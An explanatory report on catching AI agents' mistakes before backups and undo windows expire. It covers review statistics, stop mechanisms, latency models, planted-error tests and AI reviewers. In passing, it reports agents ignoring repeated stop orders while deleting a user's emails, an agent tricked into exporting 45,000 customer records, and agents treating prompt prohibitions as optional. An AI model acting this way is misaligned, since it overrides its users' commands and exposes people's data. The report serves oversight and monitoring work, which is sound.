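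Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) uses data on 22,000 developers to compare the same teams at low and high levels of AI use. At high use, the median time a change spent in review was 441% longer, and teams merged 31% more changes without any review. Incidents per change rose by 243%.

Faros sells software for measuring such things, and the comparison can't show that AI caused the differences. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. If incidents per change more than tripled while each developer merged 16% more changes, monthly incidents should have roughly quadrupled, but they rose by 58%, perhaps because the figures come from different groups of companies. Agents working independently opened fewer than 1% of the changes, so the report mostly describes people using AI tools.

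Evidence from public projects is more mixed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for human-written changes. But for 40% of agents' changes, the only reviewer was the developer who had started the agent. Whether agents' changes get independent review more or less often than people's depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer.

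Many of the reviewers of agents' work are AI systems themselves. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) looked at agents' changes to popular projects. Agents alone had reviewed 59% of the changes with a recorded review, and people alone had reviewed 10%. Human review also seems to take more work when AI wrote the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code.

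### When nobody can step in

Wang and colleagues sorted 695 reported incidents with AI agents by what went wrong between the agent and the people involved. In 60, the failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop the action before it took effect. The agent was working largely on its own in 54 of these. Examples include the PocketOS deletion and a case in which someone tricked a financial firm's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records, and the system logged the export only after the data had left.

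That is 22% of the incidents in which agents worked largely on their own, compared with 1% of the others. The collection contains only publicly reported incidents, so Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from such differences.

In a separate group of 42 incidents, people tried to intervene but failed to regain control. A research director at Meta watched an agent delete emails from her inbox and repeatedly told it to stop from her phone. It continued until she reached her computer and shut the program down, and by then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. She noticed the problem almost immediately, so D was close to zero, but she could not stop the agent from her phone.

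Many users could only let an agent run or switch it off completely. Wang and colleagues found that agents can treat a prohibition in a prompt as one request among several, so written instructions were no substitute for an intermediate control.

### Rate limits, batches and automatic stops

A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given time. The table compares the options for updating 240,000 customer records, if someone is reviewing whenever the agent is working:

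| Arrangement | Wrong records at first catch | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, one reviewer | 333 | 1 day |
| Limit of 1,000 records an hour, one reviewer | 33 | 10 days |
| No limit, ten reviewers at a time | 33 | 1 day |

The rate limit reduces how much the agent does before anyone notices, but the first catch still takes 6.7 hours. The limit should apply to all agents together, because ten agents limited to 1,000 records an hour each can still handle 10,000 an hour. A rate limit is useless against a single destructive command, such as the one that deleted PocketOS's database.

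With a batch limit, the agent handles a set number of records and then waits for someone to check a sample. If the batches are 1,000 records and the reviewer checks 50 from each, the agent does about as much damage before the first error is caught as it would with the rate limit. The two limits differ more when the reviewer is away. Between six on Friday evening and nine on Monday morning, an agent limited to 1,000 records an hour would process 63,000 and get 315 wrong. With the batch limit, it would process only 1,000 and get about five wrong, but it would then do nothing until Monday.

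A batch that passes the check may still contain errors. If five records in a batch of 1,000 are wrong, a random sample of 50 has only a 23% chance of including any of them. The reviewer would have to check about 130 records for an even chance.

In programming, a batch is a single proposed change, and these changes are getting larger. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* reports that the median change grew from 44 lines to 72 between July 2025 and June 2026. Faros recommends setting and enforcing size limits for agents.

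An automatic stop halts the agent when a measurement passes a threshold, without waiting for a person. It works best with quantities that software can count without judging whether each action is right. The SEC criticised Knight for not comparing the orders leaving its system with those entering it, which would have shown millions of orders going out for 212 coming in. A company that expects about 10,000 merges could stop its agent at 12,000. This limit would catch an agent that had started merging everyone, but not 50 wrong merges within the expected total.

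Automatic stops also interrupt good work. If a stop triggers wrongly after every 100 hours of work and the agent then waits four hours for someone to restart it, the company loses about 4% of the agent's time. With a stricter threshold that triggers wrongly after every ten hours of work, it loses about 29%. Partnership on AI warns that more elaborate monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that badly adjusted monitoring can overwhelm the people who receive its alerts.

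The stop has to work without the agent's cooperation, for example by cutting off its access to the database. Staff also need permission to use it before they know what caused the problem. Knight's engineers spent 45 minutes looking for the cause of theirs. An operator can test the stop by using it during a harmless job and timing how long the agents continue. If they continue for 30 seconds, ten agents that each handle 10,000 records an hour get through about 830 more records, four of them wrong.

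## Calculating whether the undo window is long enough

Suppose a company typically notices its agent's mistakes after 14 days and keeps backups for 35. That looks like a safe margin of three weeks, but the company could still discover 18% to 27% of the mistakes too late to undo them. D + R ≤ W is a condition on a single mistake, and D varies a great deal from one mistake to the next. To judge a whole class of actions, an operator needs a probability:

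m = the chance that D + R > W

The variable m is the chance that the damage from a mistake outlasts the undo window. If an agent makes 50 mistakes a year and m is 18%, the company should expect about nine mistakes a year that it can't undo.

### The same median with different tails

To see how m depends on the spread of latencies, take an invented median of 14 days and ignore response time for now. If latency is exponential, as the lifetimes of security flaws in code roughly were, people find half of the remaining mistakes in each 14-day period:

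m = (1/2)^(W / 14)

In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the latency follows a bell curve. With the same median and a log standard deviation of 1.5, about two thirds of mistakes come to light between day 3 and day 63. The formula is

m = 1 − Φ(ln(W / 14) / 1.5)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

| Undo window | m, exponential | m, lognormal |
|---|---|---|
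| 7 days | 71% | 68% |
| 35 days | 18% | 27% |
| 90 days | 1% | 11% |
| 180 days | 0.01% | 4% |

The two distributions nearly agree at seven days but differ by a factor of about nine at 90 days. Under the lognormal, after the first few days, the longer a mistake has been hidden, the less likely it is to be discovered on any given day. Of the mistakes still hidden on day 90, about 41% would still be hidden on day 180, compared with about 1% under the exponential.

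The median is a poor guide to m because it doesn't depend on how long the slow cases take to catch. Suppose the company in the exponential example starts catching within a day every mistake that used to take up to 35 days. Its median falls from 14 days to a day or less, but m for a 35-day window is still 18%, because the remaining mistakes still take more than 35 days to catch.

Real detection times can have a long tail too. The intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 also had a median of 14 days, but the median for espionage was 122 days, and some intruders stayed for more than a year. Agents' mistakes are probably also a mix of obvious and obscure ones, which is a reason to distrust the exponential figures for long windows.

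In Google's experience, people report or detect the majority of account hijackings and data integrity problems within 60 days, so the company sees little reason to keep soft-deleted data longer. But "the majority" could mean 55% or 99%, so m for a 60-day window could be 45% or 1%. In the invented example, m would be 5% with the exponential distribution and 17% with the lognormal.

An average is no better a guide than a median. The lognormal's average is 43 days, three times its median, and an average of 20 past incidents would have a standard error of about 28 days. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) argues that if a few long outages account for most of the total impact, the average time companies take to resolve a sample of outages is a poor estimate of the true average. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič used simulations to show that mean recovery times are poorly suited to making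 decisions.

### Estimating m from past mistakes

The simplest estimate of m is the share of past mistakes that were still undetected when the undo window closed. But a company's incident list contains only the mistakes that someone found, and those that take longest to detect are the most likely to be missing.

An audit can fill part of this gap. Suppose a company checks all of an agent's work from the past two months and finds ten mistakes. Staff or customers had already noticed six of them, after 2, 5, 9, 20, 30 and 50 days. Nobody had noticed the other four, which were 12, 25, 40 and 60 days old at the audit. Statisticians call the latencies of these four right-censored, because each is known only to be longer than the mistake's age at the audit.

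The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival times, can include them. On each day when someone noticed a mistake, it multiplies the share still hidden by

1 − d / n

where n is the number of mistakes that were still hidden and under observation, and d is the number noticed that day.

| Day | n | d | Share still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
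| 9 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 20 | 6 | 1 | 58% |
| 30 | 4 | 1 | 44% |
| 50 | 2 | 1 | 22% |

For a 35-day window, m is therefore 44%. Using only the six mistakes that people had noticed would give one in six, or 17%.

Miyagawa and Ebihara (2026), in *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis*, apply the Kaplan-Meier method to software that detects changes in a stream of data. They prove that leaving out undetected changes underestimates the average delay by more than this method does. Their proof assumes that the time when observation ends does not depend on how long detection takes. An audit on a fixed date meets this condition better than one prompted by a complaint.

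The method can't estimate anything beyond the longest observation, which here is 60 days. It is also imprecise with so few cases. The usual 95% confidence interval around the 44% estimate runs from about 10% to 78%. Even if none of 20 mistakes had outlasted the window, m could still be as high as 14%.

Without an audit, the company's records leave out mistakes that nobody has noticed yet. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) call this right truncation in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*. Epidemiologists face it when they measure the time from infection to symptoms during an outbreak, because they rarely learn of an infection before symptoms appear. Similarly, if an agent started work 60 days ago, none of its mistakes can have a recorded latency of 90 days yet. Recorded latencies are therefore biased downward. The bias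 is worse while a company is expanding its use of agents, because most of the mistakes are then recent, and a recent mistake is on record only if it was noticed quickly.

Charniga and colleagues recommend grouping cases by when they began and correcting for the delays that are still too long to observe. *Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections* (2021) describes a way to combine old and recent cases. Suppose a company knows of 20 mistakes from a year ago, and 12 of them came to light within 30 days, or 60%. It also knows of 30 mistakes from last month that came to light within 30 days. Of these 42 quick discoveries, 21 happened in the first week. The chance of discovery within a week is then

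50% × 60% = 30%

so m for a seven-day window is 70%. The recent mistakes improve the estimate for short delays, but only the old ones show how many take longer than a month. If some mistakes from a year ago are still hidden, the true m is higher.

The operator has to assume a distribution of latencies if the window is longer than any latency on record. Charniga and colleagues advise fitting several, such as the lognormal, gamma and Weibull, and comparing their fit. Distributions that fit the first month equally well can still give different estimates for day 90, so a cautious operator would plan on the highest m among them.

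### A fixed number of copies

Many systems keep a fixed number of copies and delete the oldest when they make a new one. In *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) calculated how often this leaves a long supercomputer job without a clean checkpoint. In their model, the computer saves a checkpoint every T hours and keeps the last k. Errors occur at random and are detected after an average delay of μ.

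The k checkpoints go back at most kT. In the worst case, an error strikes just before the next checkpoint, when the last clean one is already almost T old. That leaves (k − 1)T to notice the error, which is the guaranteed clean period from earlier, the retention period minus the time between copies. If latency is exponential, then

chance that the last clean copy is gone ≤ exp(−(k − 1)T / μ)

If latency never exceeds T, two copies are enough, as *Recomputation Enabled Efficient Checkpointing* (2017) notes in its treatment of detection latency.

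Wider spacing lowers the risk because the same number of copies covers a longer period. But it also means that the last clean copy is older when the damage starts, by T/2 on average, and a full restore loses that much more good work. The table shows this for seven copies and the invented median of 14 days, which corresponds to a μ of about 20 days in the exponential case:

| Time between copies | Risk, exponential | Risk, lognormal | Extra work lost, on average |
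|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 74% | 71% | Half a day |
| 7 days | 12.5% | 23% | 3.5 days |
| 30 days | 0.01% | 4% | 15 days |

Spacing the copies unevenly can reduce this conflict, and Aupy and colleagues suggest keeping some older checkpoints as a topic for future research.

A long job faces the risk again in every period. If q is the chance of an error in one period and b is the bound above, the chance of an unrecoverable error in that period is

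qb / (1 − q(1 − b))

The denominator accounts for errors that occur again while the computer repeats the period. Over n periods, the total risk is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance for a single period.

Aupy and colleagues calculated this for a ten-day job on a machine with 100,000 components, where an error occurs every 8.76 hours on average and takes about 17.5 minutes to detect. The machine keeps three checkpoints. "Waste" is the share of time in which the machine does no useful work.

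| Time to save a checkpoint | Time between checkpoints | Risk of an unrecoverable error | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | About 100 minutes, the most efficient | 0.04% | 23.45% |
| 10 minutes | 133 minutes | 0.01% | About 24% |
| 1 minute | Under 35 minutes, the most efficient | About 50% | 9.55% |
| 1 minute | 111 minutes | 0.01% | 15% |

Making checkpoints ten times faster to save raised the risk from 0.04% to about 50%, because it became efficient to save more often and three checkpoints then covered a much shorter period. An agent that saves a file every few minutes uses up a limited version history in the same way. A supercomputer job can start again from the beginning, and at a risk of 50% it would need two attempts on average, but a company can't recreate its customer records by running a program again.

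### Why latency doesn't change the best spacing

If the computer can keep every checkpoint, there is no risk of losing the last clean one, and the only question is which spacing wastes the least time. Let C be the time to save a checkpoint and E the average time between errors. Then, approximately,

waste = C / T + (T / 2 + μ + time to restart) / E

Frequent checkpoints increase the first term, and infrequent ones increase T/2, the average work lost before the error. Latency adds the same μ to the cost of every error, whatever the spacing. It therefore makes errors more expensive without changing the best value of T, which is

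T = √(2CE)

If saving a copy takes six minutes and damage occurs every 30 days, T is √(2 × 0.1 × 720), or 12 hours. T is still 12 hours whether people notice the damage after an hour or a day.

Aupy and colleagues prove that detection latency has no effect on the best checkpoint spacing when both errors and detection delays are exponentially distributed. For other distributions, the result is approximate and requires latency to be much shorter than the time between errors. Their work corrected an earlier formula by Lu, Zheng and Chien, in which the best spacing grew with latency.

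When storage is limited, they recommend calculating both the most efficient spacing and the shortest spacing that keeps the risk acceptable, then using the longer one.

### Verifying each copy

The first model assumes that someone can tell when the error happened, and therefore which checkpoint is the last clean one. Aupy and colleagues consider this assumption an important limitation. Without knowing when the error happened, a system has to try one checkpoint after another. *Soft Errors Detection and Automatic Recovery based on Replication* (2020) describes a system that restarts from the latest checkpoint and goes back to an older one if the same error reappears.

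In their second model, the computer checks its data before saving a checkpoint. If the check fails, it returns to the last verified checkpoint and repeats the work. A clean copy therefore always exists, and the computer never goes back further than one cycle of checks and checkpoints. The model needs both because a check can reveal an error but can't correct it, as *A Backward/Forward Recovery Approach for the Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient Method* (2015) explains.

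The best schedule for checks and checkpoints depends on how long each takes. Running several quick checks between checkpoints catches errors sooner, until the checks take up too much time. If checks are slow, the computer can save several checkpoints for each check, but it must then test the unverified ones after finding an error. In one example, a check took 100 seconds and a checkpoint took six, and checking every third checkpoint was best. When a check took 300 seconds and a checkpoint took 60, checking every second checkpoint was best.

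If a company keeps its last checked backup until a newer one passes, the retention period no longer limits how long damage can stay hidden, but only on the assumption that the check catches every error. If it catches an error with probability p, and the company keeps the last v verified copies, then

m = (1 − p)^v

because the last clean copy disappears once the error has passed v checks.

| Chance that a check catches the error | 1 verified copy | 2 copies | 3 copies |
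|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 14% | 86% | 74% | 64% |
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 73% |

The 60% is the average share of errors that people find when checking spreadsheets. The 14% is the chance of catching at least one of the 50 wrong merges by checking a random 50 of the 10,000, if the reviewer recognises 60% of the errors in the sample. The formula is too optimistic if the same reviewer keeps missing the same error, as with repeated spreadsheet reviews.

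Automatic checks have a similar weakness. Altenbernd and colleagues note that corruption during AI training can behave like harmless numerical noise, so a check that tolerates the noise may also accept the corruption.

Google verifies very large amounts of data by using "trust points", which are portions of data that it checks after they can no longer change. A company could similarly verify last year's completed orders once and store a copy, provided its agent can't edit the orders afterwards.

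### Damage without a clear starting point

Both models assume that each copy is either clean or damaged, but gradual damage may leave no sharp boundary between the two. Vogt and Dette (2014), in *Detecting Gradual Changes in Locally Stationary Processes*, show that the start of a change is harder to locate the more slowly and smoothly it begins. Browne (2022), in *A Change-dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change*, writes that methods that assume a sudden change can be slower to identify a gradual one.

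In *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series*, Bastian and Dette (2025) ask whether the data have moved away from a benchmark by more than a chosen amount, such as 1.5°C above an earlier average temperature, instead of asking when the change began. An operator can likewise define a copy as clean enough if it contains no more errors than the company could correct by hand.

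Suppose an agent damages ten customer records every night, and the company keeps 35 daily backups. Someone notices on day 43, and the company begins restoring on day 44. The oldest backup dates from day 9 and contains 90 damaged records.

| Errors the company can accept | Last acceptable copy | Still available on day 44? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Day 0 | No, expired on day 35 |
| 50 | Day 5 | No, expired on day 40 |
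| 100 | Day 10 | Yes |

The operator should choose the limit before an incident, because afterwards it is tempting to accept whatever copy remains. For some data, such as medical records, even one error may be unacceptable.

The damage in this example built up gradually, but each record was damaged on a particular night, so each has its own undo window. Of the 440 damaged records, 350 still have a clean version in some backup, and the first 90 to be damaged don't. Google similarly found that recovering from low-grade corruption can mean restoring different data to different points in time.

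### Working out m for one action

1. Find W for the action, using the shortest window among the things it changes. Subtract the time between copies if the window depends on scheduled backups. Waghmare and Sufi's format for describing agents' tools has an optional field for the undo window, and for saved copies it requires the operator to state what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it.
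2. List past mistakes of the same kind, including any that an audit found first. For each one, add D and R, because mistakes that are slow to notice may also be slow to trace.
3. Estimate the share that outlasts W with the Kaplan-Meier method, and calculate the margin of error. If W is longer than any latency on record, fit several distributions and use the highest result.
4. Multiply m by the number of mistakes expected in a year. Whether the result is acceptable depends on what those mistakes and prior approval would cost.
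5. Repeat the calculation when the agent, its settings or the way people check its work changes.

A new agent has no past mistakes to list, so the operator can try several plausible medians with both distributions and rely on undo only if m is acceptable in every case.

Some common errors make m look smaller than it is. The first three examples below use the exponential distribution with a median of 14 days:

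| Error | Example | Apparent m | Actual m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing W with the average latency | A 25-day window and an average of 20 days | 0% | 29% |
| Omitting response time | A 7-day window and a 2-day response | 71% | 78% |
| Ignoring the time between copies | Weekly copies, each kept for 35 days | 18% | Up to 25% |
| Combining different kinds of mistakes | A 35-day window; half the mistakes are outages noticed within an hour, and half are wrong merges with a median of 60 days | 33% | 67% for the merges |

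Response time matters most when the window is short. If a company needs two days to start restoring and its Snowflake tables have the default one-day window, m is 100% even if someone notices the mistake immediately.

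## Ways to notice damage sooner

A company can lower m, the chance that damage outlasts the undo window, by finding mistakes earlier. The table lists methods from the earliest to the latest. Partnership on AI recommends combining several, because no single control catches every failure.

| Method | Earliest it can catch damage | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on each write | As the agent saves a change | Impossible values, wrong totals, forbidden changes | Wrong values that look valid | Slower software |
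| Comparison of before and after | When the job ends | Changes outside the task | Wrong changes of the expected kind | Storing the earlier state |
| Reconciliation with an independent record | At the next matching run, often nightly | Missing, extra or mismatched entries | Errors present in both records | Explaining harmless differences |
| Release to a small group first | Minutes to days after release | Common, obvious faults | Rare or slow ones | Delay for everyone else |
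| Sampling by people | At the next review | Errors that take judgement to recognise | Rare errors | Staff time |
| Complaints | After the damage affects someone | Problems nobody thought to check for | Errors that people overlook or benefit from | Harm to customers |

### Checks on each write

The company with the duplicate customers could block any merge that deletes an order, and check after each merge that the total number of orders hasn't changed. Neither rule would have caught the 50 wrong merges, because they kept every order and put valid data in every field.

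More elaborate checks keep their own simplified record of what the data should be and compare it with the real data after every change. *FlyCatcher* (Souza, Lou and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write such checks from a program's existing tests. One planted bug made ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers, return an empty list after another program had added an item. The existing tests missed the bug, but the check detected it immediately because its own record contained one item.

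Each check cost about 60 cents to write, and running them slowed three systems by between 2.7% and 40.3%. The checks caught 26 of 1,822 planted bugs that ZooKeeper's tests had missed. The researchers inspected 30 of the missed bugs and found that 18 were harmless and the tests never triggered the other 12, which makes the low catch rate less discouraging. False alarms were rare, at 169 in 5.5 million calls, but a system that made that many calls a day would still produce 169 a day.

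Fixed rules mostly catch problems that somebody has seen before. Wu reviewed 15 incidents to see whether the automatic checks in place at the time could have caught them. None of the checks could have fully caught an incident, though two would have given a partial warning. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. The checks Wu added afterwards would largely prevent 13 of the 15 from recurring.

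### Comparing the result with something else

When a job ends, software can list every change from the saved earlier state. An agent assigned to merge customers has no reason to change prices, so a changed price is suspicious even if the new one looks reasonable. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) applies the same idea to actions, removing the ones the task required from the list of those the agent took. Any action left over was unnecessary or unauthorised, and no one had to judge its quality. GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks fell from 79% to 58% when runs that reached the right result improperly were excluded. This comparison needs a list of expected actions, which a company can write for a routine job but not for an open-ended one. It would also miss incorrect merges, since merging was the task.

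Reconciliation compares the agent's work with a record that the agent didn't produce. For instance, the customer company's payment provider has its own list of who paid for each order. If a merged customer record shows payments from cards in two people's names, someone should check the merge. A replica of the company's database, or a report built from it, wouldn't help because it would contain the same error. Even with an independent record, someone has to explain differences with harmless causes, such as a payment made just before midnight that the provider dates to the next day.

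Wu uses reconciliation to find jobs that never start. One new daily job passed its tests and appeared in the system's list of jobs, but it never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule. A program now compares the list with the schedule. At first it also corrected any differences, but a bug created a duplicate entry three times, so Wu now bars audits from changing anything they check.

### Small releases, samples and complaints

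Releasing to a small group first works best for faults that are common and immediately obvious, like the CrowdStrike update that crashed computers. Catching rare errors requires a much larger group. If one record in 200 is wrong, the first group must contain about 600 records for a 95% chance of including at least one error, and somebody still has to notice it. The company's first wrong statements drew no complaints for a month, so sending a few of them a day early would not have exposed the problem.

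People can judge whether a result makes sense, but finding rare errors by random sampling takes a lot of time. If a reviewer recognises 60% of the wrong merges they read, the company needs to check about 1,000 of the 10,000 merges for a 95% chance of catching at least one, which takes almost 17 hours at a minute each.

Reading the finished product as a user would can be more efficient, because it tests every stage of the work at once. Wu spends half an hour each week reading the assistant's messages this way, considering whether there are too many alerts, whether messages arrive on time, how much information they contain and how good the answers are. Wu does not allow programming during this time. The practice takes 26 hours a year and has continued to find more problems than the automatic checks do.

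Customer complaints are the last sign of damage to arrive, but a company can learn of problems sooner by asking customers directly. For example, it could ask customers whose records were merged to type in their current address before the first statements go out. It shouldn't show them the address on file, which might be someone else's.

### Why slow drift is hard to see

An alarm with fixed limits works badly when damage builds up gradually. Suppose a daily measurement normally averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and an alarm goes off below 35 or above 65. If an agent's errors raise the average to 56, most readings will still be well inside the limits.

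CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the small deviations:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + x − k)

Here x is today's measurement in standard deviations above normal, and k is an allowance, usually half the shift the operator wants to detect. In normal times x averages zero, so subtracting k tends to bring the sum back towards zero. After an upward shift larger than k, the sum tends to climb, and the alarm goes off when the sum passes a threshold. A second sum does the same for downward shifts.

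*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, gives an example in which the average rises from 50 to about 56.5 after the seventh value. The allowance is 0.5, the threshold is 5, and the sum is 0.14 just before the shift.

| Value | Measurement | Standard deviations above normal | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8th | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9th | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
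| 10th | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11th | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12th | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

No single value comes near 65, but the sum passes 5 on the fifth value after the shift. With these settings, CUSUM takes 10.4 checks on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, compared with 43.9 for the fixed limit. For a shift of three standard deviations, the fixed limit is slightly faster, so operators often use both.

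Even the best detector needs time. As Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, explains, each check after the change adds some evidence, and the detector has to collect enough to rule out chance. If γ is the average number of checks between false alarms, the evidence needed is about ln(γ), so

delay ≈ ln(γ) / information per check

For a normally distributed measurement that shifts by d standard deviations, each check gives d²/2 units of information. With γ at 10,000, ln(γ) is 9.2, so a shift of one standard deviation, which gives 0.5 units per check, takes about 18 checks to detect. A shift a quarter that size gives a sixteenth of the information per check and takes about 295 checks. With daily checks, detection takes about 18 days for the larger shift and almost ten months for the smaller one.

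The simple formula overestimates how long it takes to detect faint shifts. Pepelyshev and Polunchenko (2015) give a more exact version in *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods*. When each check adds little to the sum, the sum also takes longer to reach the threshold by chance, so the operator can set the threshold lower. The last two columns below use Siegmund's approximation, which *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses because it is simple.

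| Shift, in standard deviations | Simple formula, γ = 10,000 | Siegmund, γ = 10,000 | Siegmund, γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 checks | 15 checks | 6 checks |
| 1/2 | 74 checks | 49 checks | 15 checks |
| 1/4 | 295 checks | 153 checks | 30 checks |

The delay is therefore closer to five months than ten, which is still far longer than most backups last. An operator can shorten it by accepting more false alarms. For one measurement checked daily, a γ of 10,000 means a false alarm every 27 years, which is stricter than necessary. But a company that monitors 100 measurements would get a false alarm about every 100 days at that setting. Basing each measurement on four times as many records also shortens the delay. This halves the standard deviation, so a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation becomes a shift of half of one, and the delay falls from 153 checks to 49.

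Real detectors can fall well short of the theory. Itkin tested several that look for the point where a language model starts inventing facts. In theory, a detector could notice the change within about 1.3 tokens. The best ones missed more than two thirds of the cases and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch the rest. Much of the shortfall arose because the detectors' scores used less than a quarter of the information in the data.

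CUSUM also depends on an accurate baseline. If the agent was already making mistakes when the company measured the baseline, the detector will treat that level of damage as normal. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an operator may have to rebuild the calibration after a real change.

### Testing detectors with planted errors

When a detector never raises an alarm, there may be nothing to detect, or the detector may be broken. In Wu's system, 67 checks recorded passes for months without testing anything. The program that ran them looked for each check's code in one field of a settings file, but the code for these 67 was in a field with a different name, so the program ran an empty instruction each time and recorded a pass. Wu discovered this after introducing a violation to test a new check, which failed to raise an alarm. Wu's rule is now to test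 every new check this way, confirm that the alarm works, and then reverse the change.

The test should continue until the alarm reaches a person, because D doesn't end before that. When the gateway that carried Wu's messages failed for nine hours, a night-time filter silenced one alarm, a second only wrote a warning to a log, and the third, a restart program, reported success without checking. Wu now requires alarms about the gateway to use a channel that still works when the gateway is down.

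Planted errors can also measure latency, since whoever plants them knows when each one began. They should resemble the agent's real mistakes, including those that are hard to detect, and neither the agent nor the reviewers should know where they are. They also have to be harmless, so the customer company would use fictitious customers and block their statements.

Suppose the company plants 20 wrong merges and staff have eight days to notice them. If they notice 12 and miss 8, m for this kind of mistake is 8/20, or 40%. With only 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%. The test also reveals little about kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

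### AI models as checkers

AI models can read far more of an agent's work than people can. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the share of the company's code changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced an AI reviewer. InfoQ (2026) reports that reviews take about 20 minutes and that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. Anthropic sells this reviewer, and these figures don't show how many bugs it misses.

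OpenAI also has a model review every internal code change, and found that the model catches more bugs with fewer false alarms when it can read and run the surrounding code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025), an OpenAI researcher explains that the reviewer and the programming agent are the same model. The reviewer may therefore overlook the mistakes the agent is prone to make.

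Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. The same model, reviewing in a fresh session, found 27% of the errors on average. GPT-5.4, from another developer, found 38% to 40%. In the main comparison, one review by each model found a combined 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found about 52%, which was not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so some of the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

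The reviewers were much better at finding some kinds of errors than others. When GPT-5.4 also had the original request, it found 58% of factual errors but only 21% of missing functions. Most of its reports matched no planted error, though some may have identified real faults. Song worked alone and used software to match reports with errors. The models tested were from early 2026, so newer ones probably find more. The experiment used planted errors rather than Claude's own mistakes, and a model reviewing its own mistake may repeat the reasoning that caused it.

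Adding more AI checkers helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make mistakes on the same items. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers and measured the average correlation, ρ, between their errors. They calculate how many independent judges would provide as much information as n correlated ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

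Five small open models, each prompted in two ways, served as ten judges. Their correlation was 0.206, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their correlation was 0.56. They made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as expected by chance and were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

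Adding the same five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than that of the three leading models alone (93.3%), so independence doesn't make up for weak judges. Using a different kind of AI system doesn't guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a more specialised judging model.

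These experiments measured errors that checkers share with one another, so they provide only indirect evidence about errors checkers share with the agent. Still, they suggest giving a checker different information as well as using a different model. If two customers have the same name and live in the same town, several models might all approve merging their records. A checker that also had their payment history could find that they had always paid from separate accounts.

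A checker's findings also have to reach someone. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. In 100 test conversations, the automatic gate flagged none, while people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 defects. The AI judge had often detected such problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of the notes concerned the cart or the customer's confirmation of an order. The scoring form had no category for these, so the judge filed 113 of them under "brand voice". The gate didn't use the scores anyway, because it responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. The judge was weakest on errors that spanned several messages, such as "confirm my order" referring to a proposal from three messages earlier.

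An AI checker also needs to be tested with planted errors. In Wu's assistant, a model that criticises the previous day's output has found real faults, including a fabrication. But the model had two bugs, one of which led it to report that a complete text had been cut off.

### A monitoring plan for the customer records

The company's first statements go out on day 9. If it needs a day to start restoring, someone must notice the wrong merges by day 8. The following plan assumes that checking one merge takes a minute and that the reviewer recognises 60% of the wrong ones.

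| When | What the company does | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the merges | Tries to save a merge that deletes an order, and confirms that the software blocks it and alerts an engineer | 30 minutes |
| Day 0 | Has someone read the agent's first 100 merges before it continues | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Day 1 | Compares the merged records with the backup and lists merges in which both original customers had recent orders sent to different addresses | 2 hours |
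| Day 1 | Has a reviewer read 100 merges from this list, with 20 planted wrong ones mixed in | 2 hours |
| Day 2 | Matches all the merged records against the payment provider's customer list | 4 hours |
| Every week | Has someone read a few merged accounts as the customers see them | 30 minutes |

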